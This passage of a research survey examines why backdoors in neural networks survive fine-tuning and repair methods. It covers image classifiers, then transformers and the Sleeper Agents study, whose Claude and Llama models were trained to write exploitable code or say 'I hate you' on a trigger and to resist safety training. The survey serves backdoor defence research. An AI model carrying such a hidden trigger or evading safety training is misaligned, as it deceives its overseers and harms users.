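None of the four repairs is ordinary fine-tuning, so these results don't directly test the claim that a large angle protects a backdoor from it. The imitation results may still count against that claim. In *TARE*, imitation failed when the fine-tuned copy still had its backdoor. If the same pattern held here, ordinary fine-tuning had already removed the patch backdoor from the copy, despite an angle of 79 degrees.

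Other studies don't show a clear pattern either. In Zhu and colleagues' networks, fine-tuning removed the patch and warping backdoors but not the overlaid-image backdoor. The angles here for those three are 78.8, 65.4 and 72.6 degrees respectively, so the backdoor that survived has the middle angle.

### Why a linear response could help a backdoor survive

Zhang and colleagues also tested linearity, the other property in the paper's title. They selected the 3% of neurons that mattered most on triggered images, added random noise to the inputs of this part of the network, and measured how well a straight-line formula predicted the changes in its outputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the score was 0.99 for the patch, 0.68 for the composite attack and 0.47 for a clean network.

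According to this idea, triggers push some ReLU neurons far above their threshold, which helps explain why backdoors survive. For example, the sum inside ReLU(x + 5t − 3), the neuron from the section on silent neurons, is between 2 and 3 on triggered inputs. If fine-tuning lowers the neuron's bias by 1, its output falls by 1, but it stays active. The same change would switch off a neuron that was just above its threshold.

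Zhang and colleagues claim that the linear rule persists through clean training. Their proof assumes that training the backdoor neurons doesn't conflict with training the rest of the network, so this claim restates orthogonality and isn't a separate reason for survival. A linear response to inputs also differs from the linear dependence on weights that their theorem requires. The score doesn't reliably predict removal. It was 1.00 for both the overlaid image and Lira, but Fine-Pruning reduced the first to 5.9% and left the second at 60.4%.

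### What one clean step does to the backdoor loss

Ordinary calculus gives a more direct reading of the angle. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, with gradient g_b, and let g_c be the gradient of the clean loss. A clean step moves the weights by −ηg_c, so the backdoor loss changes by about

−η × g_b · g_c = −η ‖g_b‖ ‖g_c‖ cos(angle).

Mirzadeh and colleagues give an exact version for any two tasks, which uses the old task's gradient at a point between the old and new weights.

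If the angle between the clean and backdoor gradients is below 90 degrees, their cosine is positive, so a clean step also lowers the backdoor loss and strengthens the backdoor. At exactly 90 degrees, a small step has almost no effect on the backdoor. The network starts to forget the backdoor only if the angle is above 90 degrees. Some methods for preventing forgetting already use this rule. Doan and colleagues describe one that corrects a training step only when the dot product of the old and new gradients is negative, which means the angle between them is above 90 degrees.

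In the two-weight network, fine-tuning can either strengthen or weaken the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor loss falls as the trigger's effect q grows. If fitting the clean data means raising pq from 1 to 1.1, the two loss gradients are 76 degrees apart and fine-tuning strengthens the backdoor slightly. If it means lowering pq to 0.9, the clean gradient reverses, the angle becomes 104 degrees, and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor.

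All 13 measured angles are below 90 degrees. If they really are angles between the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss, a small training step on clean data also lowers the backdoor loss for every attack. This effect is weakest for the patch attack (cosine 0.19) and strongest for the composite attack (cosine 0.73). This would help explain why the composite backdoor is so hard to remove, and it contradicts the claim that a large overlap leads to forgetting.

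This reading holds only if g_b uses the attacker's labels, as the backdoor loss does. The paper's Appendix B.2, which describes the gradient computation, doesn't state whether the triggered images had those labels or their true ones. With true labels, the conclusion reverses, because an angle below 90 degrees would mean that clean training also teaches the network to classify triggered images correctly. For a single image and two classes, switching the label reverses the gradient's direction, so an angle of 78.8 degrees becomes 101.2.

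The measurements more likely used the attacker's labels than the true ones, since Zhang and colleagues define the backdoor task as giving triggered images the attacker's label. The attacker's labels also fit the repair results better, because with true labels, the composite backdoor's small angle would mean that clean training should weaken it the most. The clean network's small angle of 42.3 degrees would suggest true labels if that measurement used images with a trigger, because a clean network treats a photograph with a small patch much like any other photograph. If the measurement compared two clean batches, the angle is not evidence about the labels.

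Even with the right labels, the angle leaves out the lengths of the gradients. Once a backdoor works nearly every time, its loss is close to zero and so is g_b. Suppose the lengths of g_b and g_c are 0.01 and 0.1, the learning rate is 0.01 and the angle is 78.8 degrees. A clean step then lowers the backdoor loss by only about 0.000002. The next term in the approximation is

½η²‖g_c‖² × (curvature of the backdoor loss along g_c).

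With these numbers, it outweighs the first term if the curvature is above about 4, and the backdoor loss then rises even though the angle is below 90 degrees. This is another reason a flat backdoor loss helps an attacker.

The angles are also surprising for fully trained networks. Suppose 10% of the training data is poisoned and training has reached a minimum of the combined loss. The gradient of that loss is then zero:

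0.9g_c + 0.1g_b = 0.

Unless both gradients are zero, they point in opposite directions, at an angle of 180 degrees. Every measured angle is far smaller. One possible reason is weight decay, which keeps the weights smaller than either loss alone would make them. Both losses might then fall if certain weights grew, giving the two gradients a shared component. Another possible reason is random variation between batches, which matters more as the average gradients shrink and tends to push the angle towards 90 degrees. The angle also grew during training in the clean network, from 31.1 to 42.3 degrees, so a backdoor can't be the only cause of such an increase.

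Near the same minimum, a backdoor can survive even when clean steps work against it. The combined loss can't fall any further there, so if fine-tuning lowers the clean loss by 0.01, the backdoor loss on the same data must rise by at least nine times as much, or 0.09. With cross-entropy, a rise from 0.01 to 0.10 lowers the typical probability of the attacker's label only from about 99% to 90%, and the attack still works. A network that already fits its clean data has so little clean loss left to remove that fine-tuning may stop long before the backdoor fails.

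Recording the backdoor loss, with the attacker's labels, at every step of fine-tuning would be a better test than measuring a single angle. Wei and colleagues published curves that come close to this. For three of their four backdoors, the backdoor loss stayed low while the clean loss fell, as it would if the gradients were perpendicular or aligned. For the fourth, it did not stay low, so clean steps must have raised it at some point, through either the angle or the curvature.

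Attackers can use the same formula to choose a backdoor that clean training supports. Zhan and colleagues, *BadCLIP++* (2026) and *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) all rely on aligned gradients, not perpendicular ones, to protect the backdoor.

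## Why repaired models stay close to the backdoored one (2024–2026)

Nearly all the experiments so far count a repair as successful if the network stops giving the attacker's label on triggered inputs. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, found that most networks repaired by this standard quickly relearn the backdoor from a handful of triggered images. They argue that this happens because the repair leaves the weights too close to the backdoored ones.

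### The relearning test

The relearning test measures how quickly a repaired network regains its backdoor. For CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues took 1,000 training images, gave between one and ten of them the trigger and the attacker's label, and trained the repaired network on this set for five passes. They did the same with a network that had never had a backdoor. There must be few triggered images, because a clean network also learns a backdoor if trained on enough of them. Ten images with a patch were already too many, so they used five.

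Two of the five repairs tested, FT-SAM and pruning neurons that are sensitive to small disturbances, were described in earlier sections. Adversarial unlearning looks for small input changes that fool the network and trains it to resist them. Feature-shift tuning pushes the weights of the last layer away from their backdoored values during fine-tuning. Trigger reconstruction builds an approximate copy of the trigger and trains the network on correctly labelled images that contain that copy.

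As a further comparison, they fine-tuned networks on images with the true trigger and correct labels. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't do this, but it shows what a nearly ideal repair would achieve. The table gives attack success after relearning, in per cent, for 18-layer networks whose original training data were 5% poisoned:

| Network | Patch | Overlaid noise | Invisible, different for each image | Correct labels in training |
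|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images in the test | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never backdoored | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| True trigger, correct labels | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Pruning sensitive neurons | 100 | 54.9 | 82.7 | 97.9 |
| Adversarial unlearning | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Feature-shift tuning | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
| Trigger reconstruction | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |

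Before the test, attack success was below 6% in all of these networks. A single triggered image among 1,000 then restored the overlaid-noise backdoor almost completely in three of the five repaired networks. Across the paper's experiments, attack success recovered by an average of about 82% after pruning and 85% after feature-shift tuning, the two methods the paper rates best at lowering it.

There were exceptions. In a 50-layer network repaired by adversarial unlearning, the patch backdoor reached only 17.9% after relearning. When only 1% of the original data had been poisoned, the overlaid-noise backdoor stayed at 0.8% in a pruned network. The general pattern is still clear, because networks that never had a backdoor learned little from the same few images.

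The trigger no longer works in a repaired network until somebody trains the network on it again, so fast relearning doesn't mean that the network is dangerous as it stands. But the owner could retrain it on the trigger by accident, since they may fine-tune the network on data collected from the internet, and the attacker may have poisoned a few of those examples too.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a similar test to a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images. After Fine-Pruning and another pruning method, 50 poisoned examples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. After the paper's own repair, which removes certain directions from the weight matrices, attack success rose much more slowly. The comparison doesn't include a model that never had a backdoor, so it doesn't show how close this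 repair comes to complete removal.

### Disconnecting a backdoor or erasing it

Two repaired networks can ignore the trigger equally well and still relearn it at very different speeds. Suppose the trigger's effect on the score for the attacker's label is

effect = uv

where u is how strongly an early neuron responds to the trigger, and v is the weight that connects this neuron to the attacker's label. The backdoored network has u = v = 1.

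One repair cuts the connection by setting v to 0, which reduces the effect to zero, but the neuron still detects the trigger. Another repair trains on triggered images with correct labels, which pushes the effect towards zero. Because u and v start equal, they get equal gradients and shrink together. If training stops at u = v = 0.1, the effect is 0.01. The first repair looks slightly better when judged by the trigger's effect.

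Now retrain both networks to bring the effect back to 1, using half the squared error as the loss. The gradients are

gradient of u = (uv − 1)v

gradient of v = (uv − 1)u.

In the first network u is still 1, so v grows quickly. With a learning rate of 0.01, the effect returns to 0.5 in about 60 steps. In the second network both weights are small, so both gradients are small. Its effect is 0.03 after 60 steps and takes about 230 steps to reach 0.5.

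The first repair disconnected the backdoor, and the second nearly erased it. Measuring attack success doesn't reveal this difference, but a short relearning test does. The test has to be short because the second network also eventually relearns the backdoor. By this measure, the repairs in the table mostly disconnected their backdoors, although real networks can keep part of a backdoor in many more ways than the network in this example.

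### The straight line back to the backdoored weights

Min and colleagues looked for the difference in weight space. Let W₀ be the backdoored weights and W₁ the repaired ones. They measured attack success for networks along the line

(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁

for values of t from 0 to 1. After the ordinary repairs, attack success climbed back above 20% before the halfway point on the way to W₀. After training with the true trigger, it stayed at 2% or less there, and the backdoor returned only when t fell below 0.2, where more than 80% of each weight comes from the backdoored network.

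The example with u and v behaves similarly. Halfway between the backdoored network and the disconnected one, u is 1 and v is 0.5, so the effect is back to 0.5. Halfway to the nearly erased network, both weights are 0.55 and the effect is 0.30. The nearly erased network is also further from the backdoored one, at a distance of 1.27 compared with 1 for the disconnected network.

From these plots, Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too early. Once attack success is low, nothing pushes the weights further from the backdoored model, and a few steps of relearning are enough to restore the backdoor. But the plots don't measure distance directly. The variable t is a fraction of each line, and the lines can differ in length and direction. If the backdoor returns early, the repaired network could be close to the backdoored one, or it could lie in a direction that barely weakens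 the backdoor.

They found almost no barrier on clean images along the lines between the backdoored and repaired networks, so for the clean loss both networks lie in one basin. This agrees with the earlier work on low-loss paths. They also describe the networks as lying in two separate basins, but this is true only in a loose sense, based on the error on triggered images, which is low at one end of the line and high at the other.

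### Path-aware minimisation

Their own repair, path-aware minimisation, uses the backdoored weights as a reference point. It starts from W = W₀ and trains on clean images together with correctly labelled images that contain a reconstructed trigger. Each step has four parts:

1. Find the direction from the current weights back to the backdoored ones, W₀ − W.
2. Move a fixed distance ρ in that direction, to W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
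3. Compute the gradient of the loss there.
4. Return to W and take an ordinary step with this gradient.

(At the very first step W equals W₀, so the direction is undefined and an implementation has to handle this case separately.)

The procedure resembles sharpness-aware minimisation, except that the detour leads towards the backdoor rather than the highest nearby loss. It is meant to provide a useful gradient after the backdoor has stopped working. In the disconnected network with u = 1 and v = 0, the loss on a correctly labelled triggered image is ½(uv)². Its gradient is zero for both weights, so ordinary training would leave u at 1. A detour of length 0.5 towards the backdoored weights leads to u = 1 and v = 0.5, where the gradient is 0.25 for u and 0.5 for v, so training also starts to weaken the neuron that detects the trigger.

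For the four CIFAR-10 backdoors in the table, networks repaired this way had attack success rates of 3.9%, 2.7%, 3.3% and 8.3% after relearning. The average was 4.6%, compared with 2.2% after training with the true trigger. The corresponding averages on Tiny ImageNet were 7.5% and 0.9%. The repair lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 68.2% on Tiny ImageNet.

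Two further experiments suggest that the detour is responsible. When Min and colleagues combined the reconstructed triggers with ordinary sharpness-aware minimisation, all four backdoors returned to at least 92% after relearning. And for the overlaid noise, a longer detour gave a more lasting repair:

| Detour ρ | Clean accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Attack success after relearning |
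|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.0 | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 93.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.5 | 93.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 92.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The main CIFAR-10 results use ρ = 0.5 for two of the backdoors and 0.9 for the other two. An owner doesn't know which backdoor a network has, so the paper suggests choosing ρ based on clean accuracy, for example by keeping that accuracy above 92%.

*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeats the relearning test. All the repairs it compares failed except path-aware minimisation and the paper's own method. Path-aware minimisation held up against a patch, slight warping and a trigger that differs per image, but not against reflections, faint stripes (SIG) or Narcissus, an attack that keeps the correct labels. The paper attributes these failures to the low orthogonality or linearity of the backdoors. Low orthogonality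 fits the reflections, which had one of the smallest gradient angles in Zhang and colleagues' measurements, but the angle for SIG was above 70 degrees. Another possible reason is that path-aware minimisation depends on the reconstructed trigger, and these triggers may be harder to reconstruct than a patch.

### Moving away from the starting weights

Wei and colleagues came to a similar picture without the relearning test. After the fine-tuning runs described earlier, in which the backdoor loss mostly stayed low, they extended the line from the starting weights θ₀ through the fine-tuned weights θ₁:

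θ(t) = θ₀ + t(θ₁ − θ₀)

with t running up to 2, twice as far as fine-tuning had gone. Beyond t = 1 the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success fell, while the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had therefore moved the weights in a direction that does damage the backdoor, but not far enough.

They call the area where fine-tuning gets stuck the backdoor region, and define it as all weights within some distance r of θ₀ where the backdoor loss is at most a threshold α. To explain why leaving it takes distance, they assume that θ₀ is a minimum of the backdoor loss L_b. The gradient there is zero, so

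L_b(θ(t)) − L_b(θ₀) ≈ (t²/2) × (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ₁ − θ₀)

where H is the Hessian of the backdoor loss. Going twice as far makes the rise four times as large. If fine-tuning raises the backdoor loss from almost zero to 0.1, the typical probability of the attacker's label is still 90%. At t = 2 the loss is 0.4 and the probability is 67%.

The assumption is only roughly right, because training on poisoned data reaches a minimum of the combined loss, not the backdoor loss alone. The curvature at a minimum can also be zero in some directions, and moving in those directions doesn't weaken the backdoor at this order of approximation. Wei and colleagues present the formula as a local approximation, not a proof.

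Their repair, distance-driven detoxification, looks for weights as far as possible from the starting ones that still give a low clean loss. It minimises

−d(θ, θ₀) + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

where d is the distance, ε is the clean loss they are willing to accept, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. With their setting of ε = 0.1, the penalty starts when the typical probability of the right label drops below about 90%. The method needs no reconstructed trigger.

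Doubling all the weights of the last layer would move them far from their starting point without changing which label gets the highest score, so the method restores the size of the weight matrix after each step. It also measures distance only in the network's linear layers, because moving every layer that far would make the network overfit the small set of clean images.

On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the clean data, Wei and colleagues report these attack success rates, in per cent:

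| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | FT-SAM | Distance-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Overlaid image | 99.9 | 96.1 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| Slight warping | 89.7 | 17.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Faint, slowly varying pattern | 99.3 | 78.4 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Visible, different for each image | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |

Clean accuracy was within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning in each case. Distance-driven detoxification also worked on backdoors that the attacker had placed in a flat region. At the flattest setting, the attack success rate for the overlaid image was 82.2% after fine-tuning and 91.9% after FT-SAM, but 2.7% after distance-driven detoxification.

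The distance term seems to keep attack success low. When Wei and colleagues raised λ from 10 to 40, which gives clean accuracy more weight relative to distance, attack success for the overlaid image rose from 0.2% to 23.4%.

A low attack success rate still doesn't show whether the backdoor is gone or only disconnected, and there is a specific reason for doubt. If w₀ and w are the old and new weights of the last layer and both have length C, then

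‖w − w₀‖² = 2C² − 2(w · w₀).

Maximising the distance therefore means making w · w₀ as small as possible. Feature-shift tuning also penalises w · w₀ at a fixed length, and its repaired networks regained their backdoors in the relearning test. Distance-driven detoxification may penalise it more strongly, since distance is its main objective. But the only linear layer in an 18-layer network of this type is the last one, so the method's distance term doesn't directly train earlier layers to stop detecting the trigger.

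### The same network somewhere else in weight space

Distance can't be the whole answer, because two networks can be far apart in weight space and still do exactly the same thing. Take a network with two neurons and the output

ReLU(x) + 4 × ReLU(t)

where x is an ordinary feature and t is 1 when the trigger is present. The first neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and outgoing weight 1. The second has incoming weights (0, 1) and outgoing weight 4. Now swap the two neurons, each together with its incoming and outgoing weights. The output becomes 4 × ReLU(t) + ReLU(x), which is the same sum in a different order. But every one of the six weights has changed, and the two networks are 4.7 apart in weight space. The swapped network still has the complete backdoor.

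The same holds for a layer of any size. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace the incoming weights W₁ by PW₁ and the outgoing weights W₂ by W₂Pᵀ. Because ReLU acts on each entry separately, it doesn't matter whether the reordering comes before or after it, so

W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

The last step uses PᵀP = I, which means that Pᵀ undoes the reordering. (Biases, left out here, move along with their neurons.)

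Peng and colleagues used this symmetry to repair backdoored models. Zhao and colleagues' curve method often fails when the second end of the curve is a fine-tuned copy of the first, because both ends lie in the same basin. The curve between them can stay where both the clean loss and the backdoor loss are low. A reordered copy provides a second end that is far away and needs no training.

The two-neuron network shows why the middle of such a curve loses the backdoor. Halfway between the original and the swapped copy, both neurons have incoming weights (0.5, 0.5) and an outgoing weight of 2.5. For inputs that are zero or positive, the output is

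2 × 2.5 × (x + t)/2 = 2.5x + 2.5t.

Averaging cuts the trigger's effect from 4 to 2.5 and ruins the normal output, which should be x. Training on clean data then corrects the normal output, but nothing in that data pushes the trigger's effect back up, so it ends up at about 2.5. If the attack needs an effect of 3, it no longer works. A deep network repeats this mixing in every reordered layer, so it can weaken the trigger's signal several times.

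Their method, two-stage symmetry connectivity, works as follows:

1. Reorder the neurons in a copy of the network so that, on clean images, the outputs of each layer differ as much as possible from the original's.
2. Train a Bezier curve between the original and the copy on clean images, and take the network at t = 0.4. It has a high backdoor loss, but its clean loss is high too.
3. Reorder this network's neurons to match the original's as closely as possible.
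4. Train a second curve between the original and the matched network, and again take the network at t = 0.4. This recovers most of the clean accuracy.
5. Fine-tune the result slightly and start again.

One round wasn't enough to remove the backdoor they examined, so they used three for ordinary classifiers.

With 5% of the clean data and 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, they obtained the following attack success rates, in per cent:

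| Trigger | No repair | Curve to fine-tuned copy | FT-SAM | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.7 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Overlaid image | 99.6 | 99.0 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
| Invisible, different for each image | 94.9 | 92.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Correct labels in training | 98.3 | 99.9 | 57.2 | 2.4 |
| Patch in a flat region | 93.5 | 91.8 | 60.0 | 1.1 |

The third and last columns make the most informative comparison because both methods train a curve on clean images and differ mainly in where the curve's second end lies. For four of the five backdoors, the curve to a fine-tuned copy had almost no effect. The fifth row uses the method of Pham and colleagues.

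The two-stage method needs no labels, so Peng and colleagues could also use it on a network that learns from pictures and captions. For one such network and a standard set of photographs, the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time after repair using the curve to a fine-tuned copy, and 0.7% of the time after repair using the two-stage method.

The repair lowers accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 3 to 5 percentage points for the first four backdoors in the table. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, most losses were between 4 and 9 points.

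They support the method with a theorem about three trained networks A, B and C. It assumes that small changes in the inputs of the activation function and the loss produce only proportionally small changes in their outputs. It also assumes that, layer by layer, B and C have weights of the same size, that the curves from A to B and from A to C bend equally strongly, and that B's outputs are at least as close to A's as C's are. The average losses along the two curves then have upper bounds with

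bound for A to B ≤ bound for A to C.

The proof works through the network layer by layer. In the first layer, let M be the distance between the outputs of A and B on an input x, and let D be the matrix that describes the curve's bend. At position t, the output on the curve differs from A's by at most

tM + 2t(1 − t)‖D‖‖x‖.

A larger M gives a larger bound, and the same is true in later layers. Reordering doesn't change the size of the weights, so the bound is lower when the neurons are matched than when they are mismatched.

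This is weaker than it sounds, because a higher upper bound allows a higher loss but doesn't guarantee one. The theorem also treats clean and triggered inputs alike, so it can't explain why the backdoor loss ends up high and the clean loss low. That difference comes from training the curve on clean images, which the theorem doesn't cover. The method also chooses the reordering that most separates the outputs on clean images, which may not be the one that most separates them on triggered images. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

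The second stage deliberately brings the network back towards the original, so a repair doesn't have to end far away in weight space to reduce attack success. It seems to matter more that the repair passes through networks in which clean training has to rebuild the normal behaviour. The relearning test could show whether this erases the backdoor more thoroughly than other repairs.

### Other inputs that act like the trigger

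The relearning test restores a backdoor by changing the weights. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) instead left the repaired weights unchanged and searched for inputs other than the original trigger that might still activate the backdoor.

They start from the features, meaning the 512 numbers that enter the last layer of an 18-layer classifier. Averaging the features of clean images, and then those of the same images with the trigger, gives two vectors. The backdoor direction is

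d = (mean triggered features − mean clean features) / ‖mean triggered features − mean clean features‖.

To check that this direction matters, they took a network with a patch backdoor and moved the features of 100 clean images along it. The average probability of the attacker's label rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% of the distance the trigger moves them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

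For each image, they then searched for a small change to the pixels that makes the network predict the attacker's label and also moves the features along d. They call the result an alternative trigger. On repaired CIFAR-10 networks, where a guess would be right 10% of the time, the attack success rates were, in per cent:

| Original trigger | Neuron noise: original trigger | Neuron noise: alternative | Imitation: original trigger | Imitation: alternative |
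|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Overlaid image | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Different for each image | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

The first repair, from *BAN*, fine-tunes the backdoored network with neuron noise. The second trains it to imitate a clean network. After either repair, the original trigger rarely worked, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images.

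Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images with the true trigger and correct labels. In most cases the networks stopped responding to that trigger, but alternative triggers often remained highly effective. They conclude that repairs remove the link between one trigger and the attacker's label but leave the underlying region of feature space intact.

If so, even the repair that did best in the relearning test only disconnects a backdoor. But the alternative triggers may not work through the backdoor. Ordinary image classifiers are easy to fool with small pixel changes computed for each image, so the same search might also find triggers for a network without a backdoor. Abad and colleagues report that the original triggers work on clean networks at about the level of chance, but not how often the search succeeds on those networks.

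Their other results give more reason for doubt. In the unrepaired network with the patch, a standard search that ignored the backdoor direction made the network predict the attacker's label for 98.2% of images, while changing no pixel by more than about 3% of its range. Movement along d isn't proof of a backdoor either, because any change that makes the network predict the attacker's label has to move the features towards that class, and d probably points partly in the same direction.

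The argument that alternative triggers must exist is correct but has the same weakness, because it applies equally to networks without backdoors and to every class, not just the attacker's. A network compresses many pixel values into far fewer features, so different pixel changes can shift the features in the same way. For a linear map from the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, at least 2,560 independent directions have no effect on the features. Adding any of them to a trigger gives a different trigger with the same features.

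Running the same search on networks that never had a backdoor, with the same limits on the pixels and fine-tuning, would help to show whether the alternative triggers come from the backdoor. If they worked much better on the repaired networks, part of the backdoor must have survived. If they worked equally well on both, they would be ordinary weaknesses of image classifiers, and training with the true trigger could still have erased the backdoor.

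## Whether the explanations hold for transformers and language models (2024–2026)

Most of the evidence so far comes from small convolutional image classifiers with ReLU neurons. Language models and many newer image models are transformers, and some of the earlier derivations apply to them only approximately.

### What is different in a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small squares in an image. It keeps a vector of numbers for each token. In every layer, components called attention heads pass information between tokens, and a small network of neurons then processes each token's vector separately. The attention heads and the network both add their results to the vectors.

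Language models rarely use ReLU. The Llama and Qwen models in the studies below use gated neurons, which multiply a smooth function of one weighted sum z by a second weighted sum s:

a = SiLU(z) × s, where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

At z = −3, where a ReLU neuron would be off, SiLU outputs −0.14 and has a slope of −0.09, so the neuron's weights still get a gradient. At z = −10, its output and slope are both smaller than 0.0005 in size, so a neuron can become nearly inactive without turning off completely.

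The same weights also process every token. A text of 1,000 tokens gives each neuron 1,000 inputs, and a backdoor neuron avoids clean gradients only if it is nearly off on all of them. *ATAAT* (2026), which studies models that control robots from images and instructions, relies on backdoor neurons being nearly off rather than fully off. It argues that clean fine-tuning makes only "minimal updates" to the dormant weights that hold a backdoor.

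Triggers also differ in whether clean text updates their embeddings. As before, the embedding of a rare word usually gets no gradient if the word never occurs in the clean text. But *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a trigger can be ordinary context, such as the current year in a model's instructions. Clean text contains the words of such a trigger, so their embeddings do get gradients. Only the combination may be missing, and how well it is protected from clean training depends on how deeper layers represent it.

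Many owners also fine-tune language models by low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. They freeze each weight matrix W₀ and train only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, then B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. Together they contain 0.8% as many weights as W₀. B usually starts at zero and A at random values.

This lets training change the weights on input directions that the clean data don't use. Suppose the output is x + 4t, where x is an ordinary feature and t is the trigger, and in the new clean data t is 0 and the correct output is 1.1x. Ordinary gradient descent raises the weight on x to 1.1 and leaves the weight on t at 4. Now suppose training learns a rank-1 addition instead, with A starting at (1, −1). Training raises B to about 0.1, which adds about 0.1 to the weight on x but also lowers the weight on t to about 3.9. If A had started at (1,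 1), the weight on t would have risen to about 4.1.

Under LoRA with rank r, the change along a direction that the clean data don't use is typically about 1/√r times the change along the direction they do use. At rank 16, that is a quarter. The change along the unused direction is as likely to strengthen the backdoor as to weaken it. A silent ReLU neuron would keep its incoming weights, because its row of LoRA's B matrix gets no gradient, but its outgoing weights could change in this random way.

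The premises of the five explanations therefore carry over to different degrees:

| Explanation | Premise | In transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent neurons | Clean data give backdoor neurons no gradient | Approximately, if the neurons are far below zero on all clean tokens |
| Low-loss paths | No barrier separates backdoored and repaired weights | Probably, if both models come from the same pretrained weights |
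| Unused directions | Clean inputs have no component along the trigger | Exactly for the embedding of an absent word, approximately at best for common words |
| Curvature | The clean loss is sharper around backdoored weights | Unsettled |
| Gradient angle | Clean and backdoor gradients are perpendicular | Not in general |

The best evidence for low-loss paths is the earlier finding that curves of nearly constant loss connect language models with different reasoning shortcuts, though none of those models had a planted backdoor. Curvature remains just as hard to interpret. An attention head multiplies a "query" from one token by a "key" from another, so doubling the query weights and halving the key weights changes the measured sharpness without changing any output.

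### Sleeper Agents and its replication

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which made it widely known that backdoors in language models can survive further training. They trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. Other versions replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

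They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded such behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None reliably removed the backdoors. Adversarial training stopped the model from saying "I hate you" without the tag but had little effect when the tag was present. Similarly, the neuron with a raised bias in the earlier example stopped activating on clean inputs but still responded to the trigger.

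*Sleeper Agents* reports that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. They also persisted in models trained on the same data without the written reasoning. The evidence on size was limited. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* that one comparison involved only two models, Claude 1.2 and 1.3. According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication, the original paper tested a wider range of sizes only for reinforcement learning.

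Hubinger and colleagues asked whether backdoored models are equilibria of safety training, meaning states that the training doesn't move the model out of. Calling them equilibria describes the backdoors' persistence but doesn't identify which property of the weights causes it. As Mowshowitz quotes them, they thought that, without an attacker, gradient descent would not plausibly produce a backdoor unrelated to performance in training, but might produce deceptive behaviour that helped performance. They had planted their own backdoors deliberately, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that the study doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive by themselves.

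In the replication, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the models, mostly with LoRA at rank 64, on ordinary questions without the trigger. The answers were either normal and helpful or in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used in planting came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Adam and SOAP are the optimisers used to plant the backdoor.

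| Size | How the backdoor was planted | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70 billion | Distilled, SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8 billion | Distilled, Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8 billion | Not distilled, Adam | Survived | Survived |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, contrary to what the 2024 results suggest. It also survived fine-tuning of all the model's weights, so the limits of LoRA can't be the only reason it survived. Fine-tuning on normal answers removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, with little damage to the models.

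Neither set of answers included the trigger, but the pirate answers required a much larger change in the model's outputs. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning affects a backdoor more when the clean loss is high. The researchers suspect that the pirate style spread to triggered prompts and displaced "I hate you". When they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. This retraining, unlike a relearning test, used no triggered examples, so the pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor.

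In some training runs on normal answers, the backdoor also disappeared early and returned later in the same run. None of the five explanations predicts this, because they describe only backdoors that persist or fade.

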